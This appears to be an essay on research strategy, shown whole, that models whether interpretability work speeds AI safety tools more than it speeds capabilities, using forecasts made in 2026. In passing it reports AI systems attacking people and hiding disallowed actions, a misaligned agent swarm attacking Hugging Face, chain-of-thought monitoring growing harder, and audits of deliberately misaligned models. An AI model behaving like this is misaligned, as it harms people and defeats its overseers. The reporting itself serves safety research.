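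He also argued against moving effort from the present to the endgame, which bears more directly on interpretability. People working at the end will know more, but they'll be in a hurry, because somebody less careful may release a system first. Companies can't hire many good people quickly, and tools take time to build and debug. People may also see a fault clearly without knowing how to fix it. If the fix is to start again with a different approach, there won't be time.

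The hibernation comparison is less conclusive for interpretability than it seems, because it assumes that researchers who keep working do no harm in the meantime. Critics of early interpretability dispute that assumption, and if the work speeds up capabilities, some hibernation could be worth it. The comparison still shows that even someone who thinks interpretability should wait has no reason to want critical systems sooner.

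### Sorting the tasks

Researchers can do some interpretability work early and some later. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord explained how the value of work on a distant risk depends on its timing, and his distinctions are useful for sorting interpretability tasks.

Ord thought that specific research is usually worth more if it comes later, because we are near-sighted about the future. Somebody who works on a problem decades in advance may choose the wrong problem or the wrong approach, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. He guessed that such research could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Labelling the features of a particular model is this kind of research, and so is training probes on its activations, since a probe for this year's model doesn't work on next year's. A company should do these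 jobs for the models it is about to release, but it gains little by saving the results for later models.

Course-setting, or finding out whether research is going in the right direction, is worth more early because it improves everything that follows. AuditBench is a good example, because researchers who learn in 2026 that their tools add little to careful prompting can change the tools or, as Nanda did, move to simpler methods. If they learned this in the last year before critical systems, they would have wasted the years in between. Testing whether features are the right unit of a neural network is also course-setting. For the same reason, Ord allowed for some early specialist research when it shows whether a risk is credible or which part of it to work on.

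Self-improvement, in his sense, creates abilities that last and need little upkeep. For interpretability, this includes shared software and collections of trained tools. Haklay's agent ran its experiments in 2026 with TransformerLens, a software library from 2022, and Tan's agents searched a set of autoencoders that Google released in 2024. It also includes better ways to check explanations, which would become more valuable as AI systems do more of the explaining.

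Growth means work that produces more labour later, and Ord thought it could be worth ten times as much as direct work. If every trained interpretability researcher trains one more every two years, one person today becomes eight in six years. These people would also later have to check what the agents produce. But teaching alone isn't enough. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that a movement needs something to gather around, and interesting research attracts people who want to do research. Ord warned that growing too fast can change a movement's core values. In interpretability, that might mean attracting engineers who mainly want to improve models.

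He was least sure about how early serial work needs to start. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which is close to the longest gaps between steps in interpretability so far. In 2014, when he was writing, he also expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away. With less time left, it is easier to foresee which specific research will be useful, so doing it early loses less of its value.

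Ord sorted work by its benefits, and counting spillovers as well changes the order somewhat. Comparing audit methods on models with planted faults should help capabilities very little, so the case for doing it early is strong. Shared tools are harder to judge, because engineers can also use them to improve models.

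## How do beliefs about timelines change the net sign?

Capability spillovers from interpretability research bring critical systems forward, and the research also makes interpretability tools ready sooner. Both effects can be measured in months, so a simple model can show when a change in timelines turns a helpful project into a harmful one. The model is an illustration with invented inputs, and nobody in the dispute has proposed it.

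### A race between two dates

Let R be the readiness date and T the date when critical systems arrive. Interpretability succeeds if R comes before T. Now suppose a project brings R forward by a months and, through spillovers, also brings T forward by c months. The margin between the dates, T − R, grows by a − c months. That changes the outcome only if the margin was so close to zero that the project pushes it across. The chance of success therefore changes by about

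g × (a − c)

where g is the probability, per month, that the two dates coincide.

For example, someone might think the tools could arrive anywhere from five years late to five years early, with every month equally likely. That range covers 120 months, so g is 1/120, or about 0.8% per month. A project with a = 3 and c = 1 adds two months to the margin and raises the chance of success from 50% to 51.7%. The approximation holds as long as a and c are small compared with the uncertainty about the dates.

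The same logic appears in a model of AI regulation by the economist Li Gan. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the danger of the final system about 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company couldn't meet both limits even if it did nothing else. In practice the minimum is somewhat higher, because building the system also takes computing power. If spillovers took away three of the 30 months, the 57% minimum would rise to 64%. This would rule out success if the true productivity lay between 57% and 64%, a range the old minimum had not ruled out. In the race model,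 g measures how much probability lies in a range like that.

Suppose a is 2 and c is 1 no matter when critical systems arrive. Since g can't be negative, the project helps under every timeline, and changing the timeline only changes how much it helps. The sign can change only if a or c depends on T, so that the project helps in some cases and harms in others. There are good reasons to think both a and c depend on T.

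### Why the months depend on the arrival date

Spillovers take time to spread. The H3 architecture came out 295 days after the finding on induction heads that inspired it, and at that point it still hadn't reached a leading model. If critical systems are a year away, a finding published today will hardly affect them, so c is close to zero.

A spillover also has less to speed up when little work remains. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for this in a takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. Suppose an insight makes research computing m times as productive from the start. If the takeoff would have lasted T months, it now lasts T′ months, where

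2^(T′/12) = 1 + (2^(T/12) − 1)/√m

With m = 2, the insight shortens a 12-month takeoff by 2.7 months, an 18-month one by 3.6 months and a 36-month one by 5.1 months. It can never save more than six months, because doubling the productivity of computing power is worth at most one doubling of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates that halving research loses 4.1 months, and Gan's formula gives the same figure for an 18-month takeoff.

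As T grows, c probably rises at first, but it may fall later because others would eventually have had the same idea.

The benefit depends on T because researchers would use different tools at different dates. If critical systems arrive next year, auditors will rely on probes and other tools that already work, and a project can help by making those a little better. Deeper tools take more steps, which have to be done in order. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares this kind of serial work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. A project that speeds up an early step by three months achieves nothing if critical systems still arrive before the last step is done.

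Training people also takes years to produce benefits. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says, for example, that outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time.

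### A worked example

Take a project that slightly improves existing tools and also attacks a conceptual obstacle. If critical systems are one year away, the project brings the tools forward by half a month, and no spillovers occur in time. If they are three years away, it still saves only half a month, because nobody has finished the work that depends on the new concept, but it loses a month to spillovers, which have had time to spread. If they are ten years away, it saves three months and loses one. The last column of the table subtracts c a second time, for a reason explained below.

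| Critical systems arrive in | a | c | a − c | a − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 10 years | 3 | 1 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Average if the chances are 30%, 40% and 30% | 1.25 | 0.7 | +0.55 | −0.15 |
| Average if the chances are 20%, 70% and 10% | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.85 |

If g is the same in all three cases, the project's net effect is positive under the first set of beliefs and very slightly negative under the second, even though both have a median of three years.

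Shorter timelines don't automatically make the project worse. If the chances were 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would be +0.35, which is better than for the person who puts 70% on three years. The harm is concentrated in the middle period, when spillovers have had time to spread but the long chain of research is still unfinished. The result therefore depends on how much probability someone puts on that period, which can't be inferred from their saying they have short timelines.

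The ten-year case contributes most of the benefit, so the first result also depends on how well early work stays useful. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that if human-level AI doesn't come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. If usefulness declines at a steady rate, between 19% and 65% would remain after ten years. That would reduce the three months saved in the ten-year case to between 0.6 and 2 months, and the average from +0.55 to between −0.17 and +0.25. These are guesses about research on language models in general, and interpretability's findings have so far lasted better than its trained tools.

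### The months that other safety work loses

When a spillover brings critical systems forward by a month, interpretability researchers lose that month, and so do people who design better training methods, write security plans or negotiate regulation. These other people get no direct benefit from the interpretability project. If their loss matters as much as interpretability's, c counts twice and the result for the first set of beliefs falls from +0.55 to −0.15.

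Equal weight is only a convenient assumption. If w is the weight on other safety work, the average effect is 1.25 − 0.7(1 + w). This is positive only when w is below about 0.79, so a fairly modest concern for the time available for other safety work is enough to make the effect negative.

Some published numbers give a rough idea of what w might be, but they vary widely. Gan calculates the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of takeoff lowers the hazard (the total risk that builds up over the period). In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, one extra month lowers the hazard by 8.3 points when companies race, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

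For comparison, suppose that having interpretability ready in time lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is generous, and that g is 0.8% per month. A month's gain in readiness is then worth 0.16 points, and Gan's month is worth about 14 times as much. At that ratio, the project in the table is net positive only if spillovers shorten timelines by less than three days on average. Paul Christiano guessed that his RLHF work had about that much effect on timelines.

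A commenter under Soares's 2022 post made a much lower estimate. They thought a key variable was the time from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to human-level AI to when that AI reaches strong superintelligence. Each doubling of this period seemed worth about 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period is two years, losing a month removes 0.06 of a doubling, or 0.03% to 0.06% of that value. If this loss is treated as a change in the chance of a good outcome, w is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the project's net effect is positive.

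Gan's estimate of a month's value is therefore some 35 to 70 times the commenter's. Part of the gap comes from the scenario. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan's month also falls during the takeoff, when most of the danger occurs. At full speed, the last three months account for three quarters of the hazard. A month lost in 2027, well before a takeoff in the 2030s, should matter less, and most spillovers from early interpretability would take away months like that.

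On the commenter's view, spillovers can also be good. If a finding helps people understand sooner what powerful AI will look like, without bringing superintelligence forward as much, the period between the two gets longer. The commenter suggested that keeping the systems people build close to the frontier of what is technically possible might have this effect. Others in the thread weren't convinced. One asked why work by safety-minded researchers wouldn't bring both ends of the period forward equally. Another expected the period to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consists of.

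Even in Gan's model, a month of delay can make things worse. Some danger comes from building a stronger system, and some accumulates every month that a dangerous system exists. If all the danger is of the second kind and doesn't rise with capability, and safety knowledge grows at the same pace however fast capabilities advance, slowing down just adds months of exposure. Whether losing months does any harm depends on whether people would have used them to make something safer.

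### Where the race is close

So far g has been the same in all three cases. But if critical systems arrive at a known date, g is the chance per month that interpretability becomes ready at about that date, so it depends on how hard someone thinks the problem is. The next table shows changes in the chance of success, in percentage points. It uses a − c from the first table and leaves out the harm to other safety work.

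| Belief about when the tools will be ready | g at 1, 3 and 10 years (% per month) | Chances of 30/40/30 | Chances of 20/70/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any month for about ten years | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | +0.44 | −0.04 |
| Most likely in about three years | 0.4, 1.6, 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| Most likely in about ten years | 0.2, 0.4, 1.5 | +0.85 | +0.18 |
| Anything from months to many decades | 1.2, 0.4, 0.12 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

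Someone who thinks the tools will be ready in about three years has more reason to worry about this project than someone who thinks they need ten. If critical systems arrive in three years, the project loses more time than it saves, and the first person expects a close race between the tools and those systems. The second person thinks interpretability would almost certainly be late in that case, so a month would make little difference. They expect a close race if critical systems arrive in ten years, when the project helps. Optimism about interpretability can therefore count against a project, as long as the project does nothing for the tools that are nearly ready.

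The last row follows Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort. An extra unit of effort then adds less when the total effort will be larger. If the field does the same amount of work every year, g is inversely proportional to the time available. The one-year case therefore has a lot of influence here, even though it contributes little to the other totals.

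A smaller g doesn't reduce the harm to other safety work. In the third row, interpretability has little to lose in the three-year case because it would be late anyway, but other safety work still loses a month. If each lost month lowers that work's chance of success by 0.8 points, the results in that row fall from +0.85 and +0.18 to +0.29 and −0.46.

### Soares's objection in the model

Soares's argument about serial time amounts to saying that for a lot of alignment work, a is zero. A programme with parallel and serial parts is ready only when both are finished, so

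R = the later of (the date the parallel work ends, the date the serial work ends)

In his example, finishing all the parallel work early doesn't change R, because the serial pieces that take 25 years determine R. With a = 0 and c = 24 months, the margin goes from one year early to one year late.

When a is zero, a − c can't be positive under any timeline in the table. It is zero if the project has no spillovers and negative otherwise. This is also why a favourable ratio of safety to capabilities progress doesn't reassure Soares. Such a ratio usually compares amounts of work, while the model compares how many months a project moves each of two dates. A project can do 900 person-years of useful research and still have an a of zero.

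He was less worried about some niche theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, because its progress is more serial and the people doing it are more likely to keep dangerous results to themselves. In the model, such research has a larger a and a smaller c.

Uncertainty weakens the objection. If there is a 30% chance that the parallel work is the bottleneck for R, and a project would then bring R forward by five months, the project's expected a is 1.5 months. The steps in interpretability since 2020 have mostly not depended on one another, so the field probably isn't in the situation Soares describes for alignment as a whole. But he may be right about alignment, and an interpretability tool that arrives on time is only useful if the rest of alignment is ready too.

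The objection also applies to capabilities. A commenter on Soares's post asked for the same model of building AI. If capabilities also depend on a serial chain, and interpretability speeds up only the parallel part, then c is zero too. The commenter suspected Soares would answer that building AI needs few or no serial steps. In that case, something else holds T back, such as the supply of chips, and interpretability does little to change that except by getting more out of each chip.

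### How published models compare

Economists and philosophers have modelled the timing of safety work for some time, mostly to decide when to spend money. Cook and Corlouer model a funder who wants to maximise the chance that human-level AI goes well. The funder's stock of research grows as

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

Here R is the amount of research, not the readiness date, and x is yearly spending. The exponent η is below 1, so doubling the spending less than doubles the progress. A positive α means that earlier research makes later research cheaper, for example by splitting problems into parts that people can work on separately. A negative α means that the field is stuck on a handful of problems that only a few people can solve. λ is negative if old research loses relevance. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of the research and influence the funder has built up.

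They found that the best schedule spends between 5% and 35% of the money each year, while actual spending at the time was at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate in the 2020s was about 30% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The best rate was higher when research was either highly serial or highly parallel than when it was in between. They found the serial result surprising and left the explanation for later work.

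The steep part of their S-curve plays the role of g. A funder who can reach it should spend heavily, while one stuck on the flat part gains little by hurrying. The main difference is that c is zero throughout. Cook and Corlouer list among their limitations the assumptions that spending doesn't affect when AI arrives and that research and capabilities are independent. They acknowledge that large sums spent on safety could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in capabilities, but expect the limitation to matter little on balance. Without spillovers, beliefs about timelines can change how much to spend but can't make the research harmful. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) later estimated the value of getting these beliefs right. A funder who goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and adjusts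 spending to match, gains 40%. The opposite change gains 20%. Both figures assume that extra spending does no harm.

Cotton-Barratt weighted each timeline by its probability and by how much one more unit of work would help, which is close to the p × g weighting in the second table. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. Median estimates from colleagues at Oxford implied that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that today's work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Direct work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3).

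He then tried the opposite assumption, that every bit of work attracts more work later, and found that early AI had only two thirds of the value of later AI. The two answers differ by a factor of five because of the growth assumptions, not the arrival dates. All three cases in the tables above count as early by his definition. An interpretability project that trains new researchers falls between his two models.

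Forethought adds a factor that the race model lacks, the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, another version of the same note, gives two contributors' estimates, 29% and 54%, of how much more avoiding takeover would be worth if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027. The contributors mainly worry that a small group could seize power in a very fast transition. Adding this factor would give more weight to the ten-year case, which favours the project in the table. But g varies more than sevenfold between cases in the second table, so these adjustments are fairly small compared with the effect of how close the race is.

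The note also expects fewer good opportunities to reduce the risk on longer timelines, because governments and others will have had longer to act. This lowers g in the ten-year case. Forethought concludes that people who can start direct work now should concentrate on shorter timelines, and that funders should look further ahead. A commenter under the forum essay *Broad timelines* adds that work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to shorter ones. Likewise, in the first table, the half month saved by better existing tools appears in every row, and the rest of the benefit appears only in the last.

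### What the race model leaves out

The model treats readiness as a single moment, though partly finished tools already help. If the tools instead improve gradually, the formula stays much the same, with g as the benefit of having them one month further along. This change would raise g in the one-year case, where it is otherwise assumed to be small.

It also treats R and T as separate except through the project. But AI systems do a growing share of interpretability research, so when capabilities arrive a month sooner, the tools may come sooner too. If half of each lost month came back this way, the first set of beliefs would give +0.90 instead of +0.55, and the second would give +0.35 instead of −0.05. That depends on whether AI speeds up the steps that hold interpretability back, and nobody knows yet whether it does for the harder ones.

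T is also a single date for the whole world. Two spillovers that each bring critical systems forward by a month therefore count the same in the model, even if one helps a careful company stay ahead of a careless one and the other helps the careless company catch up.

The timing of superintelligence also affects risks other than AI. McAleese (2022) points out that delaying it tends to lower the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined. When the risk from AI is low, a delay leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented. In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even high chances of catastrophe are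 often worth accepting. In many of the scenarios he models, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On that view, spillovers may do no harm if they bring human-level AI a month sooner, but a month they take from the pause could be among the most valuable.

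## What do forecasts made in 2026 imply for interpretability?

### Amodei's two dates

Applying the race model to real forecasts requires a date for the tools and a date for critical systems. Few people have published both, but Amodei did in April 2025. He gave dates of 2030 to 2035 for a reliable "MRI for AI" and 2026 or 2027 for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Taken literally, these dates would mean the tools arrive three to nine years after critical systems.

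He can't have been that sure of the gap. In the same essay he argued that democracies could use even a one- or two-year lead over China to get interpretability ready, and that this might decide whether the tools worked in time. That argument makes sense only if he thought the two dates could fall within a year or two of each other.

Amodei's forecast date for powerful AI has since moved later, but by less than the time that has passed. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected it in as little as one to two years. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying that, if progress continues at its present rate, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a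 model's abilities to its computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That puts it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If his range for interpretability tools still holds, they will arrive roughly two to eight years after that. Fortune (2026) judged that he had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, but less so about their effects on the world.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

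Anthropic's nearer goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. It is hard to say what would count as meeting this goal, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to measure "most" against.

Another of Anthropic's dated goals is much easier to judge. The company wanted an automated way of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, so it could tell whether it had succeeded by comparing its results with theirs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026.

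Public evidence suggests that interpretability is well short of its goal. In the AuditBench tests of early 2026, the best tools worked by prompting the model, and they found a planted behaviour in a little over half of attempts. Anthropic's written descriptions of activations have since done better, but on a model that its own researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The company's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the long-term agenda of fully understanding a model's mechanisms as the team's historical focus. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the team still has about 13 months, but it no longer puts most of its effort into the programme Amodei was describing when he announced the goal.

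### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts and revises them several times a year. Its members try to date three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly one good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
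- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two forecasters expected.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

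d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. With d = 3.5, which is closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the answer is 15 months, or November 2027. Small disagreements about present trends therefore move the date by half a year. Brendan Halstead, the third member, gave a wide range. He put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, as the AI Futures Project explains, partly because he distrusted the confidence of the group's own model.

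The forecasts then changed abruptly in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report of 5 November concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

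Lifland and colleagues all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their methods give dates more than a year apart. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought errors very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

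### Why others expect it later

The November forecast relies heavily on a single report, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in it as proprietary. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed people in the field, told critics that she too wanted far more and better evidence.

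Published data from other companies suggest a slower pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real research is messy. He points to OpenAI's figures on the length of internal tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time. From June to October, this length grew far more slowly than the forecasts had implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released any of the same quality. The case for fast progress therefore relies on data that outsiders can't see, while the case for slower progress relies on data from companies that METR's report didn't cover. Both could be right if Anthropic has pulled ahead or if progress on tests doesn't carry over to research.

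The blogger Zvi takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were correcting for not having believed what the companies had said about themselves.

The longest forecasts come from the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which combines AI experts, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. This implies only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The panel answered about half a year before METR's report.

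Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fall between the extremes. In July, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, on a question that requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. The median for an easier question, with no robotics, was August 2028.

### What the dates are dates of

| Made in | Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
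|---|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling holds |
| June | Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| July | Metaculus | A general AI system, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
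| November | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November | Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 |

The forecasts in these rows differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different things. For example, an AI could run a company's research long before any AI could do every office job better than nine in ten of the people who do that job.

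None of the rows gives a date for critical systems, which could arrive before any of the milestones. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The swarm would be as misaligned as the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but more capable. This forecast is more relevant here because it is about damage, and it doesn't require a Superhuman AI Researcher. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones describes such near-term forecasts as outliers even among people who worry about these risks.

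Critical systems could also arrive later than the milestones if a company kept its automated researchers under close control. Interpretability has to be ready while people can still act on what it finds, and an audit is of little use once AI systems are designing their successors and nobody can follow the work. In the race, a Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore probably the best milestone to substitute for critical systems, although it may come a little late.

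Most of these forecasts also help little in predicting what will happen if companies slow down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, or at least without a substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption is already slightly wrong, because Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

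### The sign under each forecast

The inputs to the race model are the probabilities that critical systems arrive in one, three or ten years, so the table below converts four of the forecasts into that form. The conversion is rough and treats each forecaster's milestone as the arrival of critical systems. The project is from the earlier worked example, and it slightly improves existing tools and also tries to overcome a conceptual obstacle. The results are in months, and positive numbers mean that the tools gain on the critical systems. The last column leaves out the work on existing tools and assumes that the conceptual work causes all the spillovers.

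| Forecast | Chances of 1, 3 and 10 years (%) | Whole project | Counting the loss to other safety work | Conceptual part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November) | 60, 30, 10 | +0.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Probably by the end of 2028 (Zvi) | 40, 50, 10 | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Around 2030 (Halstead, August) | 20, 50, 30 | +0.45 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Around 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute experts) | 0, 10, 90 | +1.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 |

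The whole project comes out positive on every forecast, but on all except the one with the longest timeline, this is entirely due to the half month it saves on existing tools. The conceptual work gains 1.5 months if critical systems are ten years away, loses one month if they are three years away and changes nothing if they are one year away. It therefore helps on balance only if the chance of ten years is more than two thirds of the chance of three years. Halstead's August forecast falls just short of that threshold, and the two forecasts with shorter timelines fall well short.

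These signs don't account for how close the race is, and including that can reverse them. On the three shorter forecasts, the whole project lowers the chance of success by 0.08 to 0.28 percentage points if the tools will most likely be ready in about three years, but raises it by 0.24 to 0.82 points if they will most likely take ten. The project raises the chance in both cases only on the 2050 forecast.

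Even that answer is less reliable than it looks, because the table treats 2050 as if it were ten years away. If Cook and Corlouer's guess about how fast research goes out of date is right, at most about a third of today's work would still be useful by 2050, which would cut the three months saved to about one. The spillovers would mostly have faded too. Somebody who believes the 2050 forecast should favour findings likely to last and needn't worry much about spillovers.

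METR's report also affects the estimate of when interpretability tools will be ready. If AI speeds up interpretability by 1.7 times, as it does Anthropic's progress in general, the three to eight years left on Amodei's estimate shrink to about two to five, and the tools would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. That is still too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. These dates may also be too early, because the 1.7 figure describes progress on well-specified tests, and judging whether an explanation of a model is true isn't a well-specified task.

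### How research groups have bet

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change direction, announcing in December 2025 that over the previous year it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability" (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six others). It would try to directly solve problems "on the critical path to AGI going well", choosing those where it had a comparative advantage and measuring its progress empirically.

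None of those aims depends on a particular arrival date, and neither did most of the reasons Nanda gave elsewhere in 2025, which were about evidence. The new forecasts are also unlikely to have driven the change, because when the team announced it, Kokotajlo and Lifland still had median forecasts of around late 2029 and early 2032, respectively, for an Automated Coder.

Disappointing results had pushed much of the field the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. The maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at useful tasks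 such as detecting lies.

Anthropic's change came a year later and was based more on timing, though not on forecasts. Lindsey says the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that interpretability is already needed. Claude and other systems have attacked real people and organisations and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

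Lindsey also worries that testing models from the outside is becoming less informative. Developers can often catch a problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, interpretability will become more useful relative to the methods that beat it in the AuditBench tests, even if its own tools stay the same. In the race model, that makes it more valuable to have existing tools ready sooner if critical systems are only a year or so away.

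An 18-month horizon from December 2026 ends in mid-2028, about when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the AI Futures Project's slower extrapolations. So Anthropic's programme suits short timelines, whether or not that was the intention. The team also still does basic science, studying how models think and how their training generalises.

The company Goodfire has made the opposite bet. In October its researcher Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the 2020 study of circuits in an image classifier, claimed that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes him as saying that the neurons with several meanings in early models had ordinary and mostly fixable causes, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Goodfire estimated that about 90%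 of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron's poles are the positive and negative sides of its activity.)

Some OpenAI staff called the work a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, according to one observer, mostly thought it was fine. Zvi considers it solid and important, but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% of neurons interpretable to 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Cammarata's case for the work is that networks turned out to be more legible than he had feared, which isn't a claim about when powerful AI will arrive.

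Whether this kind of research helps or harms depends more on whether he is right than on most of the disagreements between forecasters. In the worked example, conceptual work does harm in the three-year case because the steps that depend on it take longer than three years. If the obstacle is much smaller than people thought, and those steps could be finished in time, the same work might save 2.5 months in that case too. The conceptual part would then be net positive under all four forecasts, including the two in which critical systems probably arrive by the end of 2028.

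## Can the costs be delayed or more time be bought?

The race model describes how a single project moves the two dates, but people can also move them on purpose. Researchers can lower c, the number of months by which spillovers bring critical systems forward, by keeping results away from anyone who would use them to build stronger systems. Companies and governments can push back T, the date when critical systems arrive, by slowing capabilities progress directly.

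### A ladder of publication

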